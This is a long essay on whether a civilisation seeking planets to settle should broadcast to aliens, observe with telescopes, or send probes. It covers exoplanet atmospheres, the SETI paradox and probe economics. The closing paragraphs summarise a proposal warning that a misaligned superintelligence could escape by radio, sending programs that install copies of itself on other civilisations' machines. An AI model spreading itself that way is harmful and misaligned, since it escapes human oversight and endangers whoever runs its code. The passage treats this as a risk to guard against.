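| Technology | Strong signals that happen to reach us | Weaker signals, perhaps industrial gases | Residents who keep quiet |

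A planet's orbit and size are easy to measure if it passes in front of its star. The time between these passes, called transits, is the length of the planet's year, and the fraction of starlight it blocks gives its size. TRAPPIST-1 e, about 40 light-years away, is one of the best-studied examples. According to *JWST-TST DREAMS* (2025), it has 0.92 times Earth's radius, 0.69 times its mass and a year of 6.10 days. A settler would weigh about four fifths as much there as on Earth.

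Starlight alone would warm TRAPPIST-1 e to 250 kelvin, or 23 degrees below zero Celsius. Sunlight alone would warm Earth to only 255 kelvin, but Earth's air traps heat and makes it warmer. So a settler who knows the size, mass, orbit and starlight of TRAPPIST-1 e still cannot tell whether the planet is mild or frozen without knowing about its air.

Astronomers look for atmospheres in two main ways, mostly with the James Webb Space Telescope, an infrared observatory. One is to measure which colours of starlight are missing during a transit, since each gas in a planet's atmosphere absorbs particular colours. Dark and bright patches on the star also change its colours. Webb observed four transits of TRAPPIST-1 e this way, and the patches contaminated all the results. *JWST TRAPPIST-1 e/b Program* (2025) proposes observing transits of e and its neighbour b close together in time, then dividing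 one spectrum by the other to cancel the star's contribution. Earlier searches found no atmosphere on b, as the second paper in the *JWST-TST DREAMS* (2025) series recounts. In simulations, 15 pairs of transits were enough to reveal an Earth-like atmosphere on e, but the first real data have been messier than the simulations.

The other way is to measure the planet's own glow by how much light disappears when the planet passes behind its star. A bare rock has a very hot day side and glows strongly. An atmosphere makes the day side dimmer by carrying heat round to the night side, and any carbon dioxide in it dims the planet further at a wavelength of 15 micrometres by absorbing infrared light. *Hot Rocks Survey V* (2026) reports four such measurements of the planet GJ 3473 b. The average dip was 186 parts per million, give or take 45, which is a little less than a black rock should give. But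 the single visits ranged from 33 to 371, and both bare rock and an atmosphere remain possible.

By April 2026 astronomers had published such measurements for 18 rocky planets, according to *Uniform Reinterpretation of Rocky Exoplanet Secondary Eclipse Observations* (2026). Many look like dark bare rock and a few are promising. *A Climate-Constrained Bayesian Inverse Method for JWST Rocky Exoplanet Eclipse Spectra* (2026) classes nine of the planets with published Webb results as relatively temperate, but its cut-off is 700 kelvin, hot enough to melt lead. Current data may not be enough to determine a planet's surface pressure, according to the same paper. A 500-hour Webb survey called Rocky Worlds is now adding cooler planets. It will cover up to a dozen planets, according to *Coupled Photochemical-Climate Modeling of Plausible Tenuous Outgassed Atmospheres on the TRAPPIST-1 Planets* (2026).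 Its first complete data set, for the planet GJ 3929 b, appeared in June 2026 in *GJ 3929 b as the First Complete Rocky Worlds DDT Data Set* (2026).

The best news so far came from a ground-based telescope, the Magellan Clay, which astronomers used to detect helium around LHS 1140 b, a rocky planet in its star's habitable zone. *1st atmosphere detected on Earth-like, habitable-zone world* (Anderson, 2026) describes the detection, reported in July 2026, as a first. *Researchers discover Earth-like planet with atmosphere 48 light-years away* (Boggs, 2026) gives the planet's distance. *Exploration of Exoplanet Atmospheres with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026), a review dated a month later, still lists no definitive atmosphere of this kind on any rocky planet cooler than a lava world, but it covers Webb's results, so the two need not conflict. The helium shows that the planet has some gas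 around it, but not whether there is oxygen or water underneath, which a settler would want to know next.

All these results concern small red stars (M dwarfs), because present instruments can't make the same measurements for planets of other stars. An Earth-sized planet blocks less than 0.01 per cent of the light of a star like the Sun, but nearly 1 per cent of the light of a star a tenth as wide. The review also cites findings that only the heaviest rocky planets of M dwarfs are likely to have kept their air, so the planets that Webb can examine may be poor places to settle.

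Geometry also limits observation, because present methods can study a planet's air only if the planet crosses its star as seen from Earth. Gertz estimated in 2016 that Earth's radio emissions since 1930 had passed about 7,000 stars. Those stars lie within 86 light-years, so if stars are evenly spread, about 360 lie within 32. *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO): Living Worlds Working Group* (Arney, Parenteau and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate that one star in five has a rocky planet in its habitable zone, which makes roughly 70 such planets within 32 light-years. Only about one in a hundred will cross its star as seen from Earth, so present methods can study the air of perhaps one of the 70.

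NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory, still a concept, would block out a star's glare and photograph its planet directly, so the planet would not have to pass in front of the star. *Early Exploration of the Scientific Discovery Space for the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2026) describes the aim as searching the air of about 25 potentially Earth-like planets for biosignatures. *Habitable Worlds Observatory's Concept and Technology Maturation* (2026) sets the requirement at more than 25 planets, and includes looking for water vapour and several signs of life, and checking for lifeless chemistry that imitates those signs.

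People have expected too much of such instruments before. In *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, Cortellesi (2020) expected Webb to identify industrial gases on nearby planets after a day or so of observing. Six years later, astronomers using Webb are still trying to find out which of these planets have atmospheres.

### Planets with nobody to answer

A search for biosignatures can find habitable planets that no broadcast would find, because it can detect microbes, which can't reply. The classic biosignature is oxygen together with methane. Oxygen destroys methane within about ten years, as Arney and colleagues explain, so if both are present, something must be replacing the methane quickly. On Earth, living things do this.

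The share of living planets that could answer a broadcast depends on how long life exists with and without radio. Life on Earth is roughly four billion years old and radio about a century old, so life has existed here about 40 million times as long as anyone has been able to reply to a call. If people go on using radio for a million years, the ratio will still be about 4,000 to one. If other living planets resemble Earth and we see them at random points in their history, those where nobody can answer vastly outnumber the rest, unless technological civilisations commonly survive for hundreds of millions of years.

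Telescopes would also miss some planets with life. Arney and colleagues examine what a distant observer could have seen at different points in Earth's history. Before 2.5 billion years ago, the sign of life was abundant methane alongside carbon dioxide, sometimes under an orange haze. Later, for about a billion years, oxygen may have fallen to a thousandth of today's level, and methane was also scarce. Ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light strongly, was then the best sign of life and possibly the only one, so astronomers without an ultraviolet telescope might have concluded that Earth was lifeless. Even modern Earth would be a difficult case, because its atmosphere contains so little methane.

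A biosignature is also a sign that a planet is inhabited, if only by microbes, which gives settlers a reason to avoid it. But settlers who want breathable air need oxygen, and the usual source of plentiful oxygen is life. (Starlight can also produce it by breaking up water vapour, but that tends to happen on planets that are losing their oceans.) Biological settlers may have to choose between a living planet with air they can breathe and a lifeless one where they must make their own. Telescopes can at least help them tell which kind a planet is.

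### Survey, listen, characterise, reconsider

Brin, Gertz and their allies recommend looking and listening before anyone decides to transmit. Nobody has published a version of this advice for settlers, but it adapts easily into four steps.

The survey lists the rocky planets in habitable zones within reach. If the estimate of 70 is about right, the settler has plenty of candidates and doesn't need to ask others where to find planets, which was one of the main reasons for broadcasting. If the survey finds almost none, the settler must look further away or consider sending minds as data instead of settling planets, and advice from a well-informed neighbour becomes more valuable.

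Next, the settler listens to the systems on the list. Brin thinks a thrifty civilisation would aim a short "ping" at each promising star in turn, perhaps once a year or once a decade, and a telescope that looks at each star only briefly will nearly always miss it. The SETI Institute had observed each of its stars for ten minutes, according to Gertz. Billingham and Benford therefore want an array that watches the plane of the galaxy continuously, which they estimate would cost about 20 million dollars. A settler with 70 targets could watch all of them continuously.

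Detecting a civilisation would change the plan a great deal. The settler would presumably rule out living on that planet. Any later message would be a reply to somebody known to exist, and the main international protocol on SETI calls for consultation before anybody replies. Finding no signal would change the plan much less, since silence is weak evidence that a planet is empty.

Characterising a planet means finding out about its air, water and any life. Biological settlers can rule out a bare rock. A planet with water vapour and no sign of life becomes the best candidate for settlers who can make their own air. If a planet shows signs of life, the settlers go back to listening, this time for longer and to that planet alone. Something similar has already happened with K2-18 b, where astronomers reported possible dimethyl sulphide, a gas that on Earth comes overwhelmingly from marine life.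 Vidal and colleagues call life there highly speculative, because the gas may also form without it. Radio astronomers at two sites still searched the planet for signals and found no good candidates.

The settler reconsiders broadcasting only after observing. By then it would be calling one or two named stars with a specific question, such as whether anybody objects to a ship. That is a smaller task and takes fewer resources than calling every nearby star to ask who is there.

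### The SETI paradox

The main objection to this advice is the SETI paradox, which Zaitsev, in *The SETI Paradox*, states as "Searching is meaningless if no one feels the need to transmit". He adds a factor to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets and the share of planets with life. The new factor is the share of civilisations that deliberately transmit, and he estimates it from humanity, the only example available. Humans had run about a hundred searches lasting several years in total and had transmitted for 37 hours, so their ratio of sending to searching was under one per cent. If other civilisations are like us, he concludes, the factor is close to zero and so is the number of civilisations anybody will detect.

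Gertz answers that any civilisation we detect will almost certainly be far older than ours, and he asks why the youngest should speak first. Not every civilisation could use this as an excuse for silence, because one that has had radio for a million years knows that it is not a beginner. If all civilisations followed Gertz's rule, the old ones would transmit, and silence would mean that there are no old ones nearby or that they have some reason to keep quiet.

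Kerins (2020), in *Mutual detectability*, offers a more exact way to decide who should transmit. Suppose two civilisations can each see the other's planet cross its star. Each can then work out how strong a transit signal the other receives. Kerins proposes that the side with the better evidence about the other should transmit, since it has more reason to think somebody is there. That is the side whose own planet is harder to detect.

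His measure of evidence is the amount of starlight a planet blocks over a year, ignoring distance and telescope quality. For a planet in its star's habitable zone, both sides have equal evidence when the planet's radius is about L^(−1/7) times Earth's, where L is the star's brightness relative to the Sun's. Residents of a smaller planet have better evidence about Earth than we have about their planet, so they should call. For a star with 8 per cent of the Sun's brightness, the threshold is between 1.4 and 1.5 Earth radii. An Earth-sized planet there gives us about half the signal that Earth gives its residents, so we may listen.

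Stars lighter than the Sun outnumber heavier ones by about ten to one, so in most pairings the duty to transmit would fall on the other civilisation. Kerins found one exception, K2-155 d, the only one of 74 planets with roughly Earth's temperature that lies in the strip of sky from which Earth's transits are visible. Its signal is 3.3 times as strong as Earth's, so the duty would fall on us. The planet is about 200 light-years away, so a reply would arrive about four centuries after we transmitted.

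Kerins's scheme shows that universal silence is unstable, because the incentive to call is unequal. But it assumes that both sides want contact equally and would choose similar evidence, and he sets aside the danger of calling. The scheme also suits settlers less well than people who only want to talk, because the planets a settler can study most easily tend to be those with the strongest signals. Among planets from which Earth's transits are visible, those are the ones the settler would have a duty to call.

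Cortellesi challenges the paradox on different grounds. He argues that a civilisation's air, pollution and lights make it detectable unless it chooses to hide them, so searching is pointless only if every civilisation suppresses all of these signs. He uses this to argue for METI, which he regards as the strongest signal on a scale that begins with microbes, and claims that every sound objection to transmitting applies equally to searching.

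The reworked paradox seems to me to help the other side more. If planets and civilisations are detectable by default, observers can succeed without anybody transmitting. His claim that the two positions stand or fall together is also too strong. Someone can consistently want to see without being seen. Cortellesi calls this spying, and it may be unfriendly, but the plan still works as long as others do not hide. (Whether Earth is already so visible that a broadcast adds nothing is a separate question.)

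The paradox matters much less to a settler than to someone seeking conversation. Zaitsev is concerned with whether civilisations will ever hear from one another, but a settler wants a planet, and its size, air and oceans will be there to observe even if no civilisation ever sends a message. So will any signs of microbial life, since microbes cannot choose to withhold them.

Even after observing first, settlers could travel to a planet that looked free and find it occupied, because a telescope may never reveal residents who use little power or hide on purpose. A broadcast might prompt such residents to reply, but those hiding on purpose have little reason to answer.

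### When waiting should end

A rule of observing first needs a point at which transmitting may begin. Seth Shostak, a SETI astronomer who favours transmitting, doubts that the critics have set one. Brin quotes his worry that if a disaster is possible at all, no level of risk will ever be acceptable and the moratorium will last for ever. A reader who commented under the joint letter of 2017 said a century would be fine, but asked about a millennium and requested a reference to any exit points. Zaitsev had described a similar trap, arguing that if we may answer only peaceful civilisations, and an aggressive one can always pose as peaceful, we may never answer anybody.

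Critics of broadcasting differ on how long to wait. Brin asked for a dozen years of learning, which, counted from 2010, ended in 2022. He was right about what those years would bring, since the number of known planets has risen from hundreds to more than 6,000. The letter he signed in 2017 gave no date. Gertz asked why supporters couldn't wait at least the two decades in which Shostak himself expected a detection. That period would end in the mid-2030s, but Gertz would prefer to wait much longer.

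Billingham and Benford want a moratorium until there is an international consensus, and a 2015 statement by METI's critics, reported in The Space Review, called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sends a message. Agreement has been slow. According to the joint letter, the International Academy of Astronautics sent the United Nations a proposal in 2000 for deciding such matters, and the UN noted it and filed it. Brin replies that no moratorium could be permanent because powerful transmitters will soon be in private hands. He may be right that somebody will break a moratorium, but his reply doesn't address when it should end.

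Settlers can do better than this, because they have a definite use for the information. One natural end comes when further observation would no longer change their choice. *Habitable Worlds Observatory Living Worlds Working Group* (2026) gives a formula that helps. To have a confidence c of finding at least one planet with some feature, when a fraction η of planets have it, astronomers must examine

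N = log(1 − c) / log(1 − η).

If one habitable-zone planet in ten is like Earth at some random moment in its history, and 11% of those are too young to have life, then η is 0.089 and N is 33 planets for 95% confidence. If the observatory examines 25 planets and finds no life on any, the same formula lets the settler be 95% confident that fewer than about 11% have life that the telescope could recognise. Finding none on another 25 lowers the limit to about 6%. Getting it below 1% would take 299 planets, but there are only about 70 within 32 light-years. After the settler has examined all of those with the best telescope it can build, it gains little by waiting longer until someone builds a better one.

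The launch date also limits how long a settler can observe without broadcasting. If the settler wants an answer from 32 light-years away before the ship leaves, it must broadcast at least 64 years earlier, and a few decades before that if it expects residents to think the matter over. Until that date, it gives up almost nothing by only observing. A settler that still hasn't broadcast after that has in effect decided to leave without asking. A civilisation whose star is failing, or which fears some other disaster at home, will reach the date much sooner than one that plans to found a colony every 100,000 years. Judging the harm of waiting when nobody can estimate the danger is a harder problem, which belongs with the question of who should decide.

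## The case for sending probes instead

Some questions about a planet can't be answered from a distance, however long a civilisation observes it, such as whether the air is safe to breathe and whether anything lives underground. A civilisation could learn the answers by broadcasting only if somebody replied, but it could learn them from a probe even if the planet were empty. If it can send settlers to another star, it can presumably send a probe there first, and on this view it should do that instead of broadcasting. Most writers who prefer probes were asking how aliens might contact us, so their arguments need some adapting, although Robert Freitas and Frank Tipler also wrote about settlement.

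### From messengers to machines that build

The argument began with the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell, as Frank Drake was preparing the first SETI search. In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, Bracewell (1960) supposed that the nearest advanced civilisation was about 100 light-years away, with a thousand suitable stars within that range. He doubted that it would run a thousand powerful transmitters for years when most of those stars had nobody to hear them. He expected it to send a thousand modest probes instead. Each would orbit in its star's habitable zone, run on starlight and listen for radio. A probe that picked up a transmission would repeat it back, and a conversation could begin once the residents noticed the echo.

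A transmitter near a planet needs far less power than a distant one to deliver an equally strong signal. A one-watt transmitter as far from a planet as the Sun is from Earth produces as strong a signal there as a 580-billion-watt transmitter 12 light-years away.

According to Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Bracewell favoured radio if civilisations were about 10 light-years apart and probes if they were about 100 light-years apart. He thought contact was virtually impossible at 1,000 light-years.

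Freitas (1983) turned this into a general case for probes in *The Case for Interstellar Probes*. His most important argument for a settler is that a probe sends back a description of the planetary system whether or not anyone lives there. It can also find life that has no technology, which is probably far more common than life that could answer a broadcast.

In *'Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System*, Zuckerman (2021) argues that an odd object from another star system was not an alien craft, because large space telescopes would remove any motive for sending a probe. This argument is much weaker for settlers, who must eventually travel to the planet and would want a probe to test its soil first.

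Another advantage of probes is secrecy. Freitas (1980) thought that a beacon invites disaster because it gives away the sender's position, whereas a probe can study or even contact residents without revealing its origin. It could send its reports through relays at uninhabited stars. This works well for reconnaissance but less well for settlement, because the residents will discover the settlers when they arrive.

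A probe can also wait a long time. Gertz (2016), in *ET Probes*, imagines one buried in an asteroid, coming out briefly once a century to check for radio signals. It could outlast the civilisation that launched it. Freitas cites a design study for a starship whose systems had a 99.99% chance of surviving 50 years, which implies 99.8% over 1,000 years and 82% over 100,000. Those odds depend on the craft repairing its own failed parts. So long a wait would be less useful to settlers than to people hoping to contact a species that hasn't evolved yet, but settlers would benefit from a few centuries of weather records.

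A probe that can mine and manufacture could begin the settlement itself. Freitas suggests that it might make local planets more habitable on command from home, before any colonists arrive. It could also rebuild its makers from stored data, which would remove the need for a resident willing to build a receiver.

### Copying the probe

If a machine can build all of that, it can also build another probe. In 1980 Tipler argued that this removes the main objection to probes, the expense of sending one to every star. The sender pays for a few probes, enough to be sure that one copies itself, and the copies go on to other stars at no further cost. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes his suggestion that such a machine could get a species' attention by putting a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across into orbit around its planet.

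Tipler thought probes could explore or colonise the galaxy within 300 million years. In a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, he put the initial investment below the cost of running a 10-megawatt radio beacon for a few centuries. His probes are cheap because they use present-day rockets, which are slow, and a settler with a particular planet in mind could wait tens of thousands of years or more for the first report. Faster probes need far more energy. For one self-copying probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, Freitas allows roughly a thousand times the energy the beacon would use in 300 years, which is about 10^17 joules.

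Ordinary probes are a better plan for nearby stars than self-copying ones. *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* (Valdes and Freitas, 1980) modelled both kinds travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. It assumed that an ordinary probe would take 10 years to build and a self-copying one 100, and that a self-copying probe would, on arrival, spend 500 years building a factory and then 500 years on each copy. Ordinary probes, sent one per star, returned information faster for up to about 1,000 target stars, or out to about 100 light-years. Self-copying probes were clearly better beyond about a million stars, whatever the design of the ordinary probes.

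If a self-copying probe costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, it is cheaper only when there are more than about 100 stars to explore. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the threshold is about 1,000 stars. A settler with roughly 70 candidate planets within 32 light-years is below both thresholds, so it should survey them with ordinary probes. It needs the building machinery only for the planet it chooses.

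### A planet 12 light-years away

Suppose a civilisation wants to settle a planet 12 light-years away. A broadcast would take 12 years to arrive, and the earliest possible reply would get back after 24. Ignoring the time needed to speed up and slow down, a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive after 120 years, and its first report would get back after 132. The broadcast would bring an answer 108 years sooner, but only if somebody is there and replies at once.

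| What is at the planet | Broadcast | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who answer | Reply in year 24 | Report in year 132 |
| Residents who keep quiet | Nothing | Report in year 132, which may reveal them |
| Microbes | Nothing | Report in year 132 |
| No life | Nothing | Report in year 132 |

A settler might broadcast first and launch the probe only if no reply arrives by year 24. If q is the chance of a reply as useful as a probe's report, the average wait is 24 + 132(1 − q) years, which is shorter than 132 only if q is more than 24/132, or about 18%. This threshold doesn't depend on the distance to the star. For a probe travelling at a fraction v of the speed of light, it is 2v/(1 + v), which gives 33% for a probe twice as fast and 2% for one a tenth as fast.

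In Bracewell's middle case, one suitable star in a thousand has an advanced civilisation, so q is at most 0.1% and the settler should not wait for an answer. In his crowded case, with civilisations 10 light-years apart, most suitable stars would have one and calling first would make sense. This calculation gives the same result as his rule of thumb, at least for probes this fast.

The settler could also broadcast on the day of the launch and lose no time. Any reply would reach home in year 24, when the probe had covered only 2.4 light-years, and new instructions sent at once would catch up with it in year 27. Delay is therefore a good reason not to wait for a reply, but not a reason to keep silent. Whether to broadcast depends on what it costs and what it reveals.

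### Energy and money

Freitas made two energy comparisons. The first is theoretical and asks how efficiently each method carries information, which he measures as bits multiplied by speed and divided by energy. The ratio of radio's score to a probe's is

(2c/V) × log₂(1 + S/N) / √(1 − V²/c²),

where V is the probe's speed, c is the speed of light and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. With signal and noise equal, radio is only 4 times better than a probe at its best speed, 71% of the speed of light. Freitas called them comparable. At a tenth of the speed of light, though, radio's lead grows to 20.

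This comparison is very idealised on both sides. It assumes that all the probe's mass stores data at the limit set by quantum physics, and it leaves out the light or radio that misses the receiver. Gertz and Marcy (2022) calculate in *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* that when a one-metre telescope sends visible light to Alpha Centauri, a one-square-metre receiver there catches one photon in 2 × 10^20.

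The second, more practical comparison is of energy. Freitas compares a one-gigawatt beacon running for a million years with a million 100-kilogram probes, launched one a year at a tenth of the speed of light. The beacon uses about 3 × 10^22 joules. Each probe has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10^16 joules, so the fleet needs 4.5 × 10^22. The totals are about equal, but the probes return reports on a million systems even if nobody lives in any of them. One self-copying probe with a payload of 100 tonnes would take only about 10^20 joules, or 30 gigawatts for a century.

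The fleet's total leaves out braking and assumes that no launch energy is wasted. More importantly, a settler doesn't need that beacon, because it can aim at a short list of nearby stars. The energy in one of Freitas's probes would run the 150-kilowatt Evpatoria transmitter for about 9,500 years. Billingham and Benford estimate that a listener with a receiver on the scale of the Square Kilometre Array could read Evpatoria's slowest message from 19 light-years away. Even if only one star in a thousand replied, transmitting for a year to each of the thousand would use about a tenth of the energy of a single probe.

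The result is similar when measured in money. *Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (Benford, Benford and Benford, 2008) gives a beacon's cost as aA + pP, where A is the antenna's area, P is the transmitter's power, and a and p are their unit prices. The beacon's strength depends on A multiplied by P, so the cheapest design for a given strength spends equal amounts on antenna and transmitter. At 1,000 dollars per square metre and 3 dollars per watt, a continuous beacon with an effective radiated power of 10^17 watts needs about 2 square kilometres of antenna and 0.7 gigawatts of transmitter power, and costs 4.14 billion dollars.

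Short pulses are much cheaper per watt. The Benfords estimate that an entry-level pulsed beacon with a range of 1,900 light-years would cost 1.3 billion dollars, and one with a range of about 19,000 light-years would cost 13.1 billion. Ten times the money pays for ten times the antenna area and ten times the power, which together make the beam a hundred times stronger and extend its range tenfold.

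Scaled down in the same way to a range of 12 light-years, Billingham and Benford's 1,000-light-year beacons would cost between 14 and 82 million dollars. These figures are lower limits, since the formula leaves out fixed costs and the listener needs a very large receiver. They are still tiny beside the cost of any plausible starship. The best-known design for a fusion-powered probe, Project Daedalus of 1978, had a starting mass of 50,000 tonnes, as Hippke notes. Freitas calculates that a fusion rocket needs a starting mass only five times its final mass to reach a tenth of the speed of light and stop again, but that final mass has to include the engine.

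Gertz concedes that nobody can yet compare probes and beacons exactly, because the mass and speed of the probe are unknown. He still expects any reasonable estimate to favour probes greatly, but he assumes a beacon that runs for millions or billions of years. A signal will be much cheaper for a settler who calls a few dozen stars for a few years. However, it can't provide information about an empty planet, because nobody there can reply.

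Probes also need somebody at home to receive their reports. Bernard Oliver, an early SETI engineer, objected that a thousand probes reporting from up to 80 light-years away at one bit per second would need more than a thousand 100-metre dishes. Bracewell replied that one dish could listen to them in turn. Gertz and Marcy worry about the data rate, which rises with the fourth power of the telescopes' diameter and falls with the square of the distance, and they propose a chain of relays less than a light-year apart. But they want a probe to send home a digest of a whole civilisation's broadcasts, and a planetary survey would need less data. By their figures, 100 kilograms of uranium could power the delivery of some 3 × 10^12 bits, or about 400,000 books, over 12 light-years between one-metre telescopes, which would be plenty for a survey.

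### What a settlement could pay back

In a 2018 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman asked whether a civilisation that stays at home could gain from sending machines to settle another star. He compares the energy a mission uses with the energy it could collect. The sunlight that reaches Earth's surface in a year is about a million times the energy he allows for launching a mission, and the Sun's total yearly output is about two billion times that sunlight. Over the life of a star like the Sun, a swarm of solar collectors could gather some 10^25 times the launch energy.

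The energy would stay at the other star, since shipping it home is slow and wasteful. Shulman expects the benefit to be information, such as research results, designs and entertainment, produced there and sent back by radio or laser.

Investors also discount what they receive late. At 3% a year, a payment that arrives after 132 years is worth about a fiftieth of its face value, and at 7% about a ten-thousandth. Because the gains are a million-fold or more, Shulman concludes that a mission at a tenth of the speed of light would still be profitable at current market interest rates. He assumes fast construction, however. If the factory takes the 500 years that Valdes and Freitas allowed, the first return arrives after about 632 years, and discounting at 3% divides its value by more than a hundred million. The mission would then be profitable only if its machines collected far more sunlight than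 falls on a planet like Earth.

The weakest part of the estimate is probably the assumption about ownership. The investors profit only if machines 12 light-years away keep working for them for centuries. If the colony instead becomes a new trading partner, everybody at home benefits whether or not they paid for it, so private investors have little reason to pay. Shulman recognises this and thinks a large government might fund the mission anyway.

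Drake's more basic objection was that building colonies around one's own star provides living space far more cheaply than crossing to another. Shulman similarly accepts that, for some time to come, bases in Antarctica or under the sea would protect humanity more cheaply than space colonies. His case for leaving depends on civilisation first approaching the limits of what its own planet can supply.

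### Objections to probes

Nobody can build one of these machines yet. Voyager 1 took 42 years to travel about 150 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, and at that pace it would need more than 200,000 years to cover 12 light-years. *Interstellar communication network. III. Locating deep space nodes* (2021) describes travelling even 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance in under a century as challenging for chemical rockets.

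In a 2017 talk reported in Space Daily's *Are Self Replicating Starships Practical*, the analyst Morris Jones argued that self-copying probes are probably impossible or impractical, and that ordinary probes would explore the galaxy with less technology. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) takes the opposite view and cites work that describes them as imminent. Settlers would need only ordinary probes to survey planets. But a machine that prepares a planet for colonists needs most of the abilities of a self-copying probe, so Jones's doubts apply to that stage too.

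Freitas conceded in 1980 that a planet-bound civilisation like ours would naturally choose radio, because it can't travel between stars on a large scale. He then argued that such a civilisation couldn't afford a beacon either, since a gigawatt transmitter would use about a billion dollars' worth of energy a year. But he meant a beacon that radiates in all directions, and a beam aimed at a few stars avoids most of that cost.

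Probes are also slow. Freitas answers that a probe can converse without long delays once it arrives, while each radio exchange takes a full round trip. This is a strong point if the probe travels at 71% of the speed of light, because it would arrive before a single radio exchange could finish. At a tenth of the speed of light, the two sides could complete five radio exchanges in the time the probe took to arrive.

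A slow probe may also be out of date when it arrives. If the settler waited 50 years and could then build a probe that travelled twice as fast, the faster probe would arrive ten years before the slow one. Freitas dismisses obsolescence because he expects the senders' technology to be mature, but a civilisation launching its first starship would not have mature technology.

Residents could easily mistake a probe for an attack. A fast, heavy craft would hit with the energy of billions of tonnes of TNT, and from a distance nobody can be sure that it will stop. The secrecy that Freitas values makes this worse. He suggests that a probe might give false information to make its senders seem more formidable, and residents who suspected this would have little reason to trust a message of peace. Gertz mentions a suggestion that alien probes may be waiting in our Solar System to destroy Earth when they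 detect our radio signals. If people can suspect this of alien probes, we should expect other civilisations to suspect it of ours.

The last objection is that probes are hard to recall, but this is only partly true of a single probe. An order to stop sent from home by year 108 would reach the probe before it arrived at the planet, whereas nobody can call back a radio message.

Freitas describes self-copying probes that produce 10 offspring each over 11 generations, leaving about 100 billion machines spread over the whole galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) recounts Sagan and Newman's warning that such probes, if uncontrolled, could become a dangerous infection, and that advanced civilisations might avoid building them. Valdes and Freitas's probes stop copying themselves after a fixed number of generations, which would help as long as no copying error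 removed the limit. A civilisation that wants only a handful of nearby planets can avoid the problem by using probes that don't copy themselves.

### Where a signal still helps

A civilisation looking for planets to settle has little reason to broadcast to unknown neighbours if it can send probes. Broadcasting takes few resources, but it reveals nothing about empty planets and gives up the secrecy that a probe would have kept.

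A better use of a broadcast is to announce a probe's arrival, which might prevent residents from mistaking the craft for a weapon. The probe could do much of this itself by transmitting ahead. A signal sent from one light-year away would give residents nine years' warning and need not show where the probe came from. A broadcast from home on the day of the launch would give them 108 years, enough time for them to object and for the settler to turn the probe aside, as the timetable above shows. A settler that means to respect objections should prefer the earlier warning, at least where telescopes have given some reason to think the planet is occupied.

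The case for signalling first is clearest when telescopes have already found a technological civilisation on a planet. The chance of a reply may then be well above 18%, so asking first is quicker on average as well as cheaper, and it avoids sending an unexplained probe that the residents might shoot at. The settler would not want that planet, but its residents could tell the settler about others nearby. If telescopes have found only microbes, nobody can answer, so the settler should send a probe or leave the planet alone.

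A civilisation that cannot yet build probes, like ours, can still broadcast. But it cannot use a reply to settle anywhere until it can build starships, and by then it should also be able to send probes. An early reply could still help it choose where to send its first probe.

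## What contact could bring, for good and ill

A reply is useful to a settler only if contact with its sender goes well. Nobody has evidence of how contact would go, so supporters and critics of broadcasting argue from human history and from guesses about how long-lived civilisations behave.

### What supporters hope for

In *Douglas Vakoch on The Promise and Perils of Contacting Extraterrestrials*, Vakoch, of METI International, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that some civilisations may be listening without transmitting because they want to see "some skin in the game" before they answer. Listening for beacons would never find them, but a signal might prompt them to reply.

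Vakoch also expects anyone who answers to be much older than we are. The galaxy is about 13 billion years old, so two civilisations that each last a century would almost never exist at the same time. Any we can meet have probably lasted thousands or millions of years, and he hopes they can teach us how to do the same. When he surveyed people in several countries about what they would tell another civilisation, one of the strongest messages was "Please help."

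A settler's neighbours would have to be older still. Frank Drake used to estimate that the number of civilisations in the galaxy is about equal to the number of years a typical one lasts. The galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars, so on his estimate we should expect a civilisation among the 360 or so stars within 32 light-years only if civilisations typically last about 280 million years. If civilisations spread, as in Borisenko's model, they need not last so long. A neighbour that old would have a great deal to teach the settler, but would also be far stronger.

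Borisenko claims that contact would make a young civilisation less likely to destroy itself. An old civilisation might send statistics on how young ones usually fail, although he admits that a short message could hardly explain the failures. Just detecting an old civilisation would also be evidence against the existence of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Borisenko thinks people would then give up needlessly strict rules against new technology.

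We could detect another civilisation without broadcasting, and detecting one would be less reassuring than he suggests. Even if only one civilisation in a thousand survives its dangerous inventions, we would detect the survivor, so people who relaxed their rules after hearing from it could be making a fatal mistake. Statistics from somebody who had watched many young civilisations would be much more useful. But a settler who asked for them would wait decades for the answer, and might not survive that long without them.

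Zaitsev's case for transmitting doesn't depend on a reply. In *Rationale for METI*, Zaitsev (2011) draws on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's idea that advanced civilisations need to transmit in order to go on existing, and on Sebastian von Hoerner's suggestion that civilisations die out because they lose interest. He thinks a civilisation that forbade itself to transmit would live in a kind of solitary confinement and very probably die of apathy.

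Zaitsev offers no evidence for this. Humans have hardly transmitted at all, yet their interest in other worlds has grown. A civilisation that plans to travel between stars is plainly not apathetic either. He also describes METI as selfless and objects to treating it as bait, whereas a settler's broadcast is meant to get something in return.

### A warning about AI

A newer proposal would use broadcasts to protect the listeners. In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, James_Miller and avturchin (2025) argue that people may soon build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, with goals that conflict with human goals. (avturchin is the Turchin who described hostile messages.) Such an AI could spread fastest by radio, sending other civilisations programs that would install copies of it. While people still control the transmitters, they could warn other civilisations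 never to run or build anything on instructions from Earth without first verifying that no such AI is in charge there.

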